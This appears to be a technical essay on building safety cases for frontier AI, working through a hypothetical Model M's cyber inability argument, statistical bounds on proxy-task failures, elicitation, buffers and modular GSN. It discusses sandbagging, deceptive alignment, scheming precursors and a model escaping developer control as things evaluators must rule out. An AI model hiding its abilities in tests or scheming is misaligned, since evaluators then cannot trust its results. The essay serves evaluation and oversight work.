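If lines 1 and 2 are true, line 3 must be true as well. But line 1 is a strong claim, because it means that any model with the real capability must succeed at the proxy task. *Safety case template for frontier AI* defines proxy tasks as ones where performance is correlated with the real capability. Correlation isn't enough for its argument, which requires that failure on the tasks imply there is no concern.

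To see why, suppose researchers somehow knew the true abilities of 100 models and compared them with the test results:

| | Solves the proxy tasks | Fails the proxy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Has the real ability | 15 | 5 |
| Lacks the real ability | 4 | 76 |

The test gives the right answer for 91 models, and the correlation is about 0.7, which most people would call strong, but 5 of the 81 models that fail the test (6%) have the real ability. The proxy is necessary only if no model that fails the test has the real ability. The share of failing models that have it also grows as models improve. If half of all models had the real ability and the test still missed a quarter of them, 21% of the models that failed would be dangerous.

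A capable model could fail because of how the testers set up the tasks. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends disabling internet access where it isn't essential, so that models can't look up the answers. But under C5, Model M's user has a web browser. A model that finds flaws mainly by searching public databases would fail the offline tasks but still be useful to an attacker. The testers could give Model M a saved copy of the public material with the answers removed.

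Line 1 also replaces a claim about a person using Model M with a claim about Model M working alone. A model that never completes a task itself might still tell a data analyst which part of a program looks suspicious, and the analyst might do the rest. G8 doesn't address this possibility, however realistic the tasks are, so the developer also needs G9.

### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose the developer starts by giving Model M one attempt at each of the 60 discovery tasks, and it fails them all. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

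(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

At any higher rate, a run of failures this long would happen less than 5% of the time. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three and use it when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no events doesn't show that the drug is harmless. The paper also raises the question of how thorough the detection methods were, which for Model M means how thorough the elicitation was.

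The next table applies the bound to a user with 100 independent attempts:

| Failures in a row in testing | 95% upper bound on success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

Sixty failures in 60 attempts are compatible with a model that would almost certainly succeed for a persistent user. Even 300 failures in a row can't rule out a 63% chance of success. If the testers make as many attempts as the user can, and all of them fail, they can't rule out a 95% chance. To reach the 5% in C7 this way, the developer would need 5,841 failures in a row.

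These are worst cases rather than predictions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a Bayesian method for small tests, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. For Model M, its formula gives a 62% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts after 60 failures, and a 25% chance after 300. Both figures are lower than the worst cases but still far above 5%.

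Bowyer and colleagues also explain why the most common error bar, the observed success rate plus or minus about two standard errors, is useless here. With no successes, the standard error is zero, so the developer would report a rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty after only 60 attempts. The exact interval used above tends to be too wide, so they prefer other intervals. That fault is tolerable in an inability argument because a bound that is too high errs on the side of caution.

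Developers should also state which bound they use. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval as 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), which is 6.0% for 60 failures, compared with 4.9% for the one-sided bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the confidence level is also a choice. At 99% confidence, the one-sided bound would be 7.4%.

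The bound is a finding that could be wrong, so it goes in a goal directly above the test report, as in G14, rather than in a context, where the attempt budget goes. SCSC requires numerical goals wherever the strategy is numerical.

### When attempts are not independent

Suppose the developer reached 300 failures by making five attempts at each of the 60 tasks. Those attempts aren't independent if Model M tends to fail the same tasks each time. In the extreme case, where it either always or never solves a given task, the four extra attempts add no information, and the bound stays at 4.9% instead of falling to 1.0%. The correct bound is probably between the two.

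*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the same 60 tasks gives a lot of information about the model's performance on those 60. But G1 is about software that no tester has seen, so adding new tasks is more useful for this argument than repeating old ones.

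Dependence between attempts also changes the user's chance of success. If Model M always succeeds against 1% of targets and never against the others, its average success rate is 1%. But 100 attempts at one randomly chosen target have only a 1% chance of producing at least one success, because the last 99 attempts have the same result as the first. If the attempts were independent, the chance would be 63%. A user who tried 100 different randomly chosen targets once each would also have about a 63% chance.

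The developer can avoid much of this difficulty by giving Model M as many attempts in the test as the user would have. It gets 100 attempts at each of the 60 tasks, and a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. Evaluators call this measure pass@100. NAAIMES advises evaluators to combine attempts in the way that fits what they want to measure, which here is whether a user with 100 tries succeeds at least once.

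Each task is now a single trial, so it no longer matters whether attempts at the same task are independent. If Model M solves none of the 60, the formula gives an upper bound of 4.9% on its chance of solving a similar new task within 100 attempts. G14 and G15 use this figure, which is just below the 5% in C7. Testing both suites takes 12,000 runs and costs up to $120,000.

The tasks themselves must still be independent, which is why the argument includes G11. One broken tool could make Model M fail all 12,000 runs. So could a fault at the company running the model. NAAIMES mentions wrongly formatted prompts and compressed versions of a model that perform worse than the original. The ten easy control tasks in G19 are meant to catch such faults, because a working Model M should solve them. NAAIMES also recommends reading the transcripts of failed runs.

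A poor choice of prompt is harder to notice, since the model may still pass the easy tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) finds that standard confidence intervals ignore variation from prompt wording and model settings. This problem gets worse with more data, because the interval keeps shrinking around an answer that depends on one prompt. Model M's developer should therefore spread the 100 attempts at each task over several prompts and kinds of scaffolding.

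### Checking the argument from the bottom up

SCSC advises authors to check whether the goals beneath each parent goal are enough to support it. It also lists questions for reviewers, including whether the evidence covers the whole conclusion, whether separate strands are independent, how directly the evidence bears on the claim, and how much can change before the argument fails.

G14 and G15 are fragile. If Model M solved one of the 60 discovery tasks, the upper bound would rise from 4.9% to about 7.7% and G6 would lose its support. The two bounds also have to hold at the same time. *Scoring What Matters* warns that several 95% intervals don't give 95% confidence in all of them at once. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer can allow 2.5% for each suite, but each suite then needs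 72 tasks, so the developer should write 12 more for each.

C7 limits the chance of a successful attack only for one user with one target. At a 4.9% success rate, 1,000 such users would carry out about 49 successful attacks. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tasks per suite. Long before that point, the developer would probably learn more by testing for a margin of safety on easier tasks.

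G10 depends on tuning. According to NAAIMES, one of the most common and consequential mistakes is to tune prompts on the same tasks that produce the final results. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. To have 60 evaluation tasks per suite, Model M's developer needs 200 to 300 tasks per suite in total. Some of the tuning tasks must be easy enough for Model M to solve occasionally, because if it fails them all, the testers can't tell a good prompt from a bad one.

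G10 also supports G6 and G7. If the testers used poor scaffolding throughout, the discovery and exploitation results would both be misleading, so a reviewer shouldn't count them as two independent pieces of evidence. The same applies to the other shared goals.

The evidence for G2 and G5 is less direct, because G2 depends on what outside reviewers can think of and G5 depends on a forecast. G5 also has to account for falling prices. If the price of computing halves during the six months, the user can buy 200 attempts at a target for $1,000, but the developer has tested only 100.

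The weakest claim is G9, that a person's help makes no difference. The 12,000 automated runs provide no evidence for it. Its evidence is the study of 20 data analysts, none of whom solved a task with Model M's help. By the same formula, that result is compatible with a success rate as high as 13.9%, or about one in seven, far above the 5% in C7. The study would need 59 analysts with no successes to bring the bound below 5%. At four weeks each, as in C1, that is 236 weeks of work. *Safety case template for frontier AI* adds that participants in such experiments may be less motivated than real attackers.

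The developer can't honestly assert G1 until it has run a larger study. Until then, it could mark G9 as undeveloped, or remove G9 and narrow G3 and G4 to what Model M can do on its own. With the second option, G1 would become "Model M alone cannot attack software at apprentice level during deployment", which leaves out the analyst who asks Model M for advice and does the rest by hand.

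## Where do published templates place proxy-task evidence?

Model M's argument used separate elements for the test result (solution Sn1, under goal G14), the claim that the proxy tasks are valid (G8 and G9), and the claim that elicitation was good enough (G10). Published templates put these in different places and sometimes combine two of them in one element. The placement matters because a reviewer can easily see that a goal has nothing beneath it, but may never notice that a claim is missing from the diagram.

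Clymer and colleagues and Feakins and colleagues use GSN. *Safety case template for frontier AI* uses CAE because its simpler visual syntax helps readers who know neither notation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* also uses CAE. Buhl and colleagues sketch a hierarchy of claims and call the whole hierarchy the argument, as GSN users do, whereas in CAE an argument is the link between one claim and its support.

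Clymer and colleagues use GSN's shapes in their diagrams but depart from its rules. Their colour-coding is harmless, but their instructions for combining probabilities treat horizontally connected goals as alternatives, so that only one has to be true. A reader who knows the standard would assume that all of them must be true.

### The test result

Capability tests come late in Clymer and colleagues' method. The developer (1) defines the system and the deployment decision, (2) specifies unacceptable outcomes, (3) justifies assumptions about the deployment, (4) divides the system into subsystems, (5) assesses each subsystem on its own, and (6) assesses the harm that subsystems could do together. A subsystem is a small group of models, software and people, such as a model and a second model that monitors its output.

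Some goals in the diagram need no capability test. One is that outsiders will not steal the model weights without meaningful help from AI systems, which is part of the step 2 goal that all weights will remain on the developer's servers. This depends only on the thieves and the developer's security, so the developer addresses it in step 3 with evidence from auditors who try to break in.

Proxy-task results belong in step 5, where the developer estimates the chance that a subsystem makes at least one competent attempt at a catastrophe and the chance that one succeeds before anyone catches an attempt. An inability argument can put an upper limit on either probability.

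Testing one model on its own does not help with step 6. For that step, Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of bioweapon research as the number of cooperating AI systems rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Model M's argument has a gap here because C4 limits the user to 100 attempts at a target, but no element settles whether one attempt can build on what another has found.

Their table of outcomes, routes and proxy tasks also translates into GSN, once the developer has negated every entry. The bioweapon row becomes three goals, from top to bottom:

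- Terrorists cannot develop a bioweapon with the model's help.
- The model cannot give a terrorist detailed instructions for a bioweapon.
- The model cannot score above 50% on the questions about bioweapon development.

The developer still has to add the test report as a solution, with a goal above it, and two connecting claims: that asking for instructions is the easiest route open to terrorists, and that any model able to write the instructions would score above 50%. Clymer and colleagues use "strategy" for the attacker's planned route to harm, whereas a GSN strategy describes the developer's reasoning. Copying their strategy column into GSN's parallelograms would therefore put attack plans where the developer's reasoning belongs.

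*Safety case template for frontier AI* has a longer chain from the objective to the test result. Each step down depends on a side-claim, which is a claim that must be true for the step to work. The template numbers the side-claims C1.x to C8.x:

| Step | Side-claim | Support for the side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| From overall risk to cyber risk | C1.x: The list of risk areas is adequate, and acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one | Outside assessments and standard hazard analyses |
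| From cyber risk to conventional and novel attacks | C2.x: These two types cover all attacks | None, because it is true by definition |
| From conventional attacks to risk models | C3.x: The developer has chosen the right risk models | Published risk research or outside review |
| From a risk model to task suites | C4.x: The tasks and pass marks are adequate | Experiments and expert estimates |
| From adequate testing to tasks and pass marks | C5.x: No other aspect of the proxy tasks matters | None |
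| From a task suite to evaluation setups | C6.x: The setups address the risk model | Expert input |
| From a setup to a result | C7.x: The testers did not underelicit the model's ability | Elicitation records, audits and fine-tuning |
| From underelicitation to its causes | C8.x: Too little effort and sandbagging are the only key causes | None |

An evaluation setup is a way of running the tasks. The model can work alone in a fully automated setup, or people can attempt the tasks with its help through a chat window in a human uplift experiment. The template recommends automated tests in addition to human uplift experiments because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent from the model, and that agent might do better than the attacker could by chatting with the model.

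The lowest claim in the chain gives the test result for one task suite in one setup. The evidence beneath it is the test data and any independent review of that data. This follows SCSC's advice that the goal above a solution should state exactly what the evidence shows.

However, the template's example of such a claim, that the system "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline", is slightly too weak. A model that matched the baseline would satisfy this claim, yet it could give a non-expert an apprentice's skill, which the higher-level claim rules out. The lower claim should be that the system scored below the baseline.

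Buhl and colleagues' sketch puts the test result in an evaluation report, along with the methodology and the evaluation script. The report supports the claim that the model has not crossed a capability red line, a level of ability that the developer has chosen after consulting experts. Because the same document contains the score and the reasons for trusting it, the reasons are easy to overlook.

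### The claim that the proxy is valid

Clymer and colleagues make the validity of the proxy tasks a separate claim, but the wording weakens it. The claim is that a red team has designed tasks "intended to be such that" a model unable to do them could not carry out the harmful plan. This would be true even if the tasks failed to meet that intention, so a developer who copied the sentence into a goal could support it with the red team's design notes alone. The goal should instead be that a model unable to do the tasks is unable to carry out the plan.

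*Safety case template for frontier AI* splits validity into two claims. One is that the tasks are adequate, meaning that success at them strongly indicates success in a real attack. The other is that the pass marks are adequate, meaning that they separate scores by how useful the model would be to each type of attacker. To set the marks, testers need to know how data analysts and apprentices would score with only internet search.

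Suppose a model scores 30% on the discovery suite. The model is probably of little help if analysts score 25% and apprentices 60%, but the same score is alarming if apprentices score only 28%. Model M's argument avoids most of this difficulty by using only apprentice-level tasks, so that even one solved task is too many. This makes the test less informative, because a total failure doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding.

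Besides experiments and expert estimates, the template suggests prediction evaluations as evidence for both claims. These test how accurately someone can forecast a model's results in untested conditions. They would be especially useful here because a task suite is a poor proxy if experts who have seen its scores still cannot predict how models perform on a realistic practice network.

The template also lists two objections. The first is that testers may choose tasks the model does badly on, perhaps because the company wants to release the model. Outside approval of the tasks would help prevent this. The second is that adding up scores may miss abilities that matter in combination. A model might do modestly at both discovery and exploitation but be good at passing information from one stage to the other.

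This second objection undermines C5.x, one of the template's unsupported side-claims. According to C5.x, the only aspects of the proxy tasks that matter are the choice of tasks and the pass marks, but the way scores combine also matters. An author working in GSN should therefore make C5.x a goal and support it with tests of complete attacks.

The problem is harder for Buhl and colleagues because their objective is numerical, a yearly risk below 10⁻⁷ of an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The claims that support it are about red lines, which are levels of ability rather than probabilities.

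If 1,000 people a year try to cause such an event with the model's help, each with the same small and independent chance of success, that chance must be below about 10⁻¹⁰ to keep the yearly risk below 10⁻⁷. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30 billion failures in a row to show that the chance is this low. Model M's tests gave an upper bound of 4.9%, which is about 490 million times too high.

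The developer also needs to claim that a model below every red line poses a risk of less than 10⁻⁷ a year, and proxy tests can't establish this. Buhl and colleagues list expert consultation as the evidence for the red lines. Experts may be able to say which abilities are worrying, but it is hard to see how they could justify a probability that small.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* avoids having to connect test scores to a numerical limit by making its objective qualitative: the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It argues that such a connection would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet achieve. Buhl and colleagues also expect early safety cases to use broad objectives or capability thresholds, and later ones to move towards measured risk.

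The qualitative objective is more honest for now, but it gives the developer much freedom to decide what "unacceptable" means. A GSN author can limit that freedom by adding a context that defines the word, for example by naming the attacker and the level of help.

### The claim that elicitation was good enough

Clymer and colleagues separately claim that fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's ability at the proxy tasks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* includes this as side-claim C7.x, attached to the step that leads to the result. In Buhl and colleagues' list of evidence, it would fall under the methodology in the evaluation report. A developer who put that report in a GSN solution without adding a goal about elicitation would have made no claim about elicitation.

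According to *Safety case template for frontier AI*, how much elicitation effort is enough depends on the attacker. Limited elicitation may be enough for unskilled attackers. For skilled ones, testers should use the best available methods, including tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning. They should keep revising these on practice tasks until the model stops failing for spurious reasons and further work brings little improvement. The elicitation goal should therefore specify the attacker. For example, the claim "Elicitation matched what a technical non-expert could achieve" may be true even if the tests fall far short of what a government could achieve.

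The template's evidence for adequate effort varies in strength. A governance audit may show that a company follows good procedures, but this is weak evidence of what the model can do. Independent reviewers can learn more from the transcripts of individual runs. Fine-tuning results are even more direct evidence, since the testers have tried to improve the score. Public leaderboards let testers compare their scaffolding with other people's, though some attackers will keep their best methods secret.

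The meaning of C7.x also depends on the setup. In an automated test the main worry is poor scaffolding, while in a human uplift experiment it is that participants may be less skilled or determined than real attackers. In Model M's argument, G10 supports the results of the automated runs, but the user study under G9 has no goal about the analysts' skill or motivation. The developer should add one, such as "The analysts in the study were as skilled and determined as the users defined in C1".

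### Margins and buffers

A margin of safety is the distance between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. A buffer is an allowance for how much the model may improve after testing. The developer needs the margin to be larger than the buffer.

In Clymer and colleagues' illustration, testers measure the margin by ranking cyber tasks by difficulty, with an autonomous attack on a real target as the hardest. If the model can complete nothing harder than the second easiest task, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that task and the real attack.

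To compare a margin with a buffer, the developer must measure both in the same unit. One possible unit is the time a skilled person would need for the task. Suppose a model can do hacking tasks that take a person one hour, and a real attack takes 20 hours. The margin is a factor of 20, or about 4.3 doublings. If the length of task the model can do doubles every four months, it will reach about 2.8 hours by the end of a six-month deployment. To reach 20 hours by then, it would have to double about every six weeks.

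These figures are invented, and a real developer would need evidence for the rate of improvement. Progress may also be uneven. Clymer and colleagues mention chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, as a breakthrough that substantially increased what models could do. A single advance like that could use up several doublings at once.

Testers can also measure a model's margin by how much help it needs. *Safety case template for frontier AI* describes a setup in which a person can prompt a struggling model, adjust its scaffolding or give it other guidance. The testers vary the amount of help to find the least that lets the model succeed. A model that needs ten hints per task has a larger margin than one that needs a single hint, although both would score zero working alone. This measure would be a useful addition to Model M's argument, where the tests record only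 success or failure.

Buhl and colleagues list their two buffers under assumptions in the scope of the safety case. One covers a year of better scaffolding and prompting, and the other covers additional training that uses over 10% of the original training compute. For their hypothetical model, which took 10²⁶ operations to train, that is more than 10²⁵ operations. The training buffer needs an exact figure to be usable, because "over 10%" sets a minimum with no maximum, so a reviewer could not tell when further training had exceeded the buffer.

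The material Buhl and colleagues list under assumptions would go into different GSN elements. "This safety case applies until improvements exceed the buffers" sets the scope, so it is a context. "A year of better scaffolding will add no more than two doublings" is a forecast that could be wrong, so it should be a goal. Their evidence list includes an analysis that extrapolates trends to predict improvement after release, which can support that goal. G5 and G13 in Model M's argument are arranged this way.

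*Safety case template for frontier AI* includes the buffer in the capability threshold rather than giving it a separate element. It recommends sufficiently conservative thresholds in response to the objections that attackers may have better scaffolding than the testers and that a government may have better training data.

Showing only the final pass mark keeps the diagram small but makes the allowance hard to check. Suppose apprentices score 40% and the developer sets the pass mark at 20%. A reviewer who sees only the 20% can't tell that the developer halved the apprentices' score as a precaution, or judge whether that was enough. Separate goals for the apprentices' score and the expected improvement would let reviewers challenge both.

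### Translating between CAE and GSN

Most elements of *Safety case template for frontier AI* have a counterpart in GSN, but side-claims have several, depending on what they assert:

| Element in the CAE template | Element in GSN | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | The system cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level |
| Argument that divides a claim into parts | Strategy | Argument over the listed risk models |
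| Argument that replaces a claim with a similar one | Strategy | Argument by performance on proxy tasks |
| Side-claim with support | Goal | C4.x: The tasks and pass marks are adequate |
| Side-claim that is true by definition | Justification | C2.x: Every attack is either conventional or novel |
| Side-claim about the world without support | Undeveloped goal | C8.x: Underelicitation has only two key causes |
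| Evidence | Solution, with a goal above it | Fine-tuning report |
| Definition | Context | An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience |
| Claim outside the template's scope | Undeveloped goal | The system poses no unacceptable biological risk |
| Defeater | Objection, in the notation added in version 3 | Testers may have chosen tasks that the system fails |

In the translation, the author must decide what kind of statement each unsupported side-claim is, so C2.x and C8.x end up in different shapes. Context is also inherited, so a definition of "technical non-expert" beside the top goal applies to every goal below it. The template instead capitalizes defined terms to point readers to a table of definitions at the back.

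GSN has no direct equivalent of a side-claim's position in CAE. In the CAE diagram, C4.x is attached to the argument that leads from the risk model to the proxy tasks, so its role in that step is clear. In GSN, it becomes one more goal under a strategy. In Model M's argument, for example, strategy S2 leads to G6, which is about Model M's failure on the tasks, and to G8, which is about how hard the tasks are. G8 is there to show why the failure matters, but the diagram connects both goals to S2 with the same kind of arrow.

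CAE also has names for different kinds of argument. The template mainly uses decomposition, which divides a claim into parts, and substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. A decomposition fails if a part is missing, such as a risk model that nobody thought of, while a substitution fails if the two things are not similar enough, for example when a set of exercises does not resemble a real attack. Both become parallelograms in GSN. An author can preserve the difference by using "Argument over" for decompositions and "Argument by" for substitutions, but readers would need to know the convention.

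Translating from GSN to CAE raises the opposite problem, because CAE's basic elements are claims, arguments and evidence, with no separate shapes for contexts, assumptions and justifications. C4, the limit of 100 attempts in Model M's argument, would have to go into the top claim or a table of definitions. The author would then have to check by hand that every test allowed that many attempts.

### Arguments in which failed tests are only part of the support

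Feakins and colleagues built their GSN example to show how a safety case could cover a system's whole life. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. The argument divides this goal by hazardous events and works through two of them, output about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide aims its developers did not intend. Each event has three goals, which are that the developer has put sufficient controls in place during development, at deployment and after deployment.

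The CBRN branch has these claims and evidence at the bottom, where X stands for a figure that the developer would fill in:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Steps taken before training limit the model's ability to produce CBRN content | Filtering of the training data, with an X% fall in harmful output compared with earlier models |
| Later training limits the output of CBRN content that the model has learned | An X% reduction from training on human feedback, and a defence against jailbreaks |
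| Basic written principles and oversight limit CBRN output | Over X hours of manual red-teaming before a jailbreak |
| Verification limits malicious actors' access | Tiered access, with fine-tuning only for identified organisations and researchers |
| Monitoring after deployment detects CBRN output | Monitoring results with an X% control rate |

(A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards.)

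The tests in this branch measure how well the safeguards work, and they support the goal that the capability for hazardous output is "sufficiently controlled". The branch is therefore closer to a control argument than to an inability argument, and none of its evidence shows the model failing a proxy task. Some of the evidence could count against inability. For example, if red-teamers needed 500 hours to find a jailbreak and the model then gave them usable weapon instructions, the safeguards were strong but the model had the dangerous capability.

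Data filtering is the exception, because a model that never saw certain information may be unable to supply it. But a percentage fall from earlier models is the wrong measure for an inability claim. If the old model answered 80 of 100 dangerous questions correctly and the new one answers 40, harmful output has fallen by 50%, but the new model may still be dangerous. Harmful output can also fall because the model refuses more often. Feakins and colleagues themselves write that developers cannot completely design out CBRN capability, because the training data is so large.

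A developer could use the filtering evidence to support an inability claim by fine-tuning the filtered model on the proxy tasks and then testing it. The result would go in a new goal under development, "The filtered model cannot do the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning". The filtering would help explain a low score. But a user could find some of the removed information online and give it to the model, so the tests should allow for that.

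The extra goal would fit awkwardly beside the existing ones. GSN treats goals under the same parent as jointly necessary, but a model that lacks the ability doesn't need monitoring to stop it from using that ability. The developer may still want both in case the inability claim is wrong. If so, the parent goal should be about the combination, for example "Limited ability and the remaining controls together keep CBRN risk acceptable".

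One of the solutions in Feakins and colleagues' example is a claim that training on human feedback limits CBRN output by X%. That claim belongs in a goal, with the test report as the solution.

### The same tests in arguments about scheming

A model's failure on a test can support conclusions other than inability to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues describe an argument from the absence of precursor capabilities, which they class as a trustworthiness argument. If tests show that a model lacks abilities such as awareness of its own situation, it could not be faking good behaviour, because it would not know when to fake. The developer can then put more trust in the good behaviour that testers observed. In GSN, this argument needs a goal about how the model behaved as well as one about what it cannot do.

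Google DeepMind used similar tests, of stealth and situational awareness, to support an inability claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro. This argument needs no goal about good behaviour, but it does need one stating that scheming requires both abilities. Without that goal, showing that the model lacks only one of them would not be enough. The goal has the same role as G8 in the argument for Model M, and a reviewer should examine it just as closely. Balesni and colleagues also wrote about safety cases for scheming in 2024, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* describes their categories as similar to those of Clymer and colleagues.

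The deceptive alignment branch in Feakins and colleagues' example also includes evidence about situational awareness. Researchers would examine a model's internals for signs that it knew it was being tested, and would report that under X% of examples showed such signs. This would show that awareness is rare, but not that the model is incapable of it, since a model that recognises a test in 2% of cases can recognise tests. The evidence could support a goal about how often the model behaves in a certain way, but to support an inability claim, testers would need to try to elicit the awareness.

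### Reusable patterns from January 2026

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* is intended to cover many kinds of AI safety case, not only inability cases. It sorts claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, and a single safety case can combine several types of each. It uses "template" for the blueprint of a whole safety case and "pattern" for a reusable piece of argument. SCSC uses these terms differently, so an author who draws on both sources should say which meaning applies.

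Its four patterns cover abilities that developers discover only by testing, systems with no agreed correct answers to test against, models that keep changing, and decisions based on risk thresholds. Where there are no agreed correct answers, a developer may argue that a new system is no worse than an existing one. That argument doesn't show that the new system lacks a dangerous capability, because if the existing system can already help an amateur hacker, the new one may help just as much.

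The paper's definitions also show how easily proxy-task evidence ends up in the wrong place. The paper lists "evaluations" as an example of both arguments and evidence. Both uses make sense, because a developer can reason from evaluations and also cite their results. In GSN, the reasoning would be a strategy and the results a solution, with a goal between them.

### The placements compared

The table compares where proxy-task evidence appears in the four works with the most detailed arguments about dangerous capabilities, and includes Model M's argument for reference.

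| Argument | Notation | Test result | Validity of the proxy | Elicitation | Allowance for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | GSN, with alternatives | Claim that the systems fail the tasks even after fine-tuning | Separate claim, worded as the red team's intention | Separate claim that fine-tuning is reliable | Margin measured on easier tasks |
| Buhl and colleagues | Hierarchy of claims | Evaluation report supporting the claim about red lines | Expert consultation on the red lines | Methodology in the evaluation report | Buffers listed as assumptions in the scope |
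| *Safety case template for frontier AI* | CAE | Lowest claim, with results as evidence | Side-claim C4.x | Side-claim C7.x | Conservative pass marks |
| Feakins and colleagues, CBRN branch | GSN | Solutions that measure safeguards | None, as there are no proxy tasks | None; red-teaming hours measure resistance to jailbreaks | Monitoring after deployment |
| Model M | GSN | G14 and G15, above Sn1 and Sn2 | G8 and G9 | G10 | G5 |

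## How do modules and away goals separate biological, cyber and autonomy claims?

The argument for Model M uses 19 goals to cover one kind of attacker in one domain. The developer would also have to argue that the model cannot help someone make a biological weapon and cannot survive on its own outside human control. A single diagram would be very hard to read and would repeat the same claims about elicitation and faulty tests in every branch. Modular GSN, an extension of the core notation, lets the developer split the argument into modules, which are self-contained parts that different teams can write. An author who needs a claim from another module cites it with an element called an away goal.

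*Safety case template for frontier AI* uses CAE, has no away goals, and leaves its biological and loss-of-control claims undeveloped. The modular version of Model M's argument below therefore draws on the GSN standard and on experience with aircraft.

### Origins in avionics

Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, developed modular GSN for Integrated Modular Avionics, then a new kind of aircraft electronics. In these systems, many functions share a set of computers, and engineers can move a function from one computer to another. Each move would invalidate a safety case written for one fixed arrangement, and writing a case for every possible arrangement would cost too much. Kelly therefore divided the safety case along the same lines as the system, so that engineers could replace a part of each without changing the rest.

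He compared this with a way of specifying software in which each component guarantees certain results if certain conditions hold. In a safety case, a module's guarantees are the claims it establishes, and the conditions are the claims, evidence and context it takes from other modules.

*The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial on the mission computer of an aircraft that the UK Ministry of Defence was buying from BAE Systems. An industry group wrote a modular safety case for the computer's software alongside the conventional one, which kept the risk to the project low. The group's member companies had found that getting approval for a change often cost at least as much as the original approval, and they wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead. The group learned from the trial how to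 write modular arguments, but it was still developing its method for reassessing only the affected parts, so the trial did not show that modular arguments save money.

### The elements of modular GSN

Each module has its own identifiers, so the biology team and the cyber team can both have a goal called G1. An author makes a goal public by putting a small module symbol in its corner. Authors of other modules can then cite it by drawing an away goal, which repeats the claim word for word, keeps its identifier and names the module it comes from.

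Nobody may put further goals or evidence beneath an away goal in the module that cites it. If the cyber team thinks a claim about elicitation needs more support, it has to ask the elicitation team to add some. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, explains that an away goal is only a reference to the real goal, which may or may not have support. Evidence added beneath the reference would not support the real goal.

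An author who cites an away goal asserts that the cited claim supports the goal above it, and that the claim's context is consistent with the context and assumptions that apply to that goal. The second assertion is easier to overlook. SCSC clarified this point in version 3 of the standard.

The main elements are these:

| Element | Appearance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Public mark | Small module symbol on an element | Authors of other modules may cite this element |
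| Away goal | Rectangle with a line across it and a module's name below the line | Repeats a public goal from that module |
| Away solution | Half-circle on top of a rectangle | Repeats a reference to evidence |
| Away context | Context element with a module's name added | Repeats a context |
| Away assumption or away justification | Half-oval on top of a rectangle, marked A or J | Repeats an assumption or justification, usually in a contract module |
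| Module reference | Rectangle with a small tab at the top left | Refers to the whole argument in another module |
| Contract reference | Rectangle with tabs at the top left and bottom right | Refers to a contract module, which argues how goals in other modules support this one |

A module reference is less precise than an away goal. If the developer supported a claim about cyber risk by citing the whole cyber module, a reader would not know which of the module's conclusions supported the claim.

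An author can also attach an away goal to a goal or strategy as background when a justification needs its own argument. For example, an away goal could replace J1 and point to a full argument that discovery and exploitation cover every relevant attack.

### Seven modules for Model M

Suppose Model M's developer sets up a top module, three domain modules and three shared modules. Each domain module covers one route to harm to keep the example short, but a real domain module would need a public goal for each type of attacker.

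| Module | Public goal | Cited in |
|---|---|---|
| Top | G1: Model M poses no unacceptable risk of severe harm during deployment | None |
| Bio | G1: Model M cannot raise a biology novice to graduate level at developing a biological weapon during deployment | Top |
| Cyber | G1: Model M cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level at attacking software during deployment | Top |
| Autonomy | G1: Model M cannot survive and copy itself outside the developer's control during deployment | Top |
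| Autonomy | G2: Model M cannot scheme | Integrity |
| Elicitation | G1: Testers got at least as much out of Model M on the proxy tasks as any user in scope could | Bio, Cyber, Autonomy |
| Integrity | G1: Model M did not hide ability in the tests | Bio, Cyber, Autonomy |
| Integrity | G2: Model M's failures on different tasks have no common cause | Bio, Cyber, Autonomy |
| Deployment | G1: Model M's weights stay on the developer's servers during deployment | Bio, Cyber, Autonomy |

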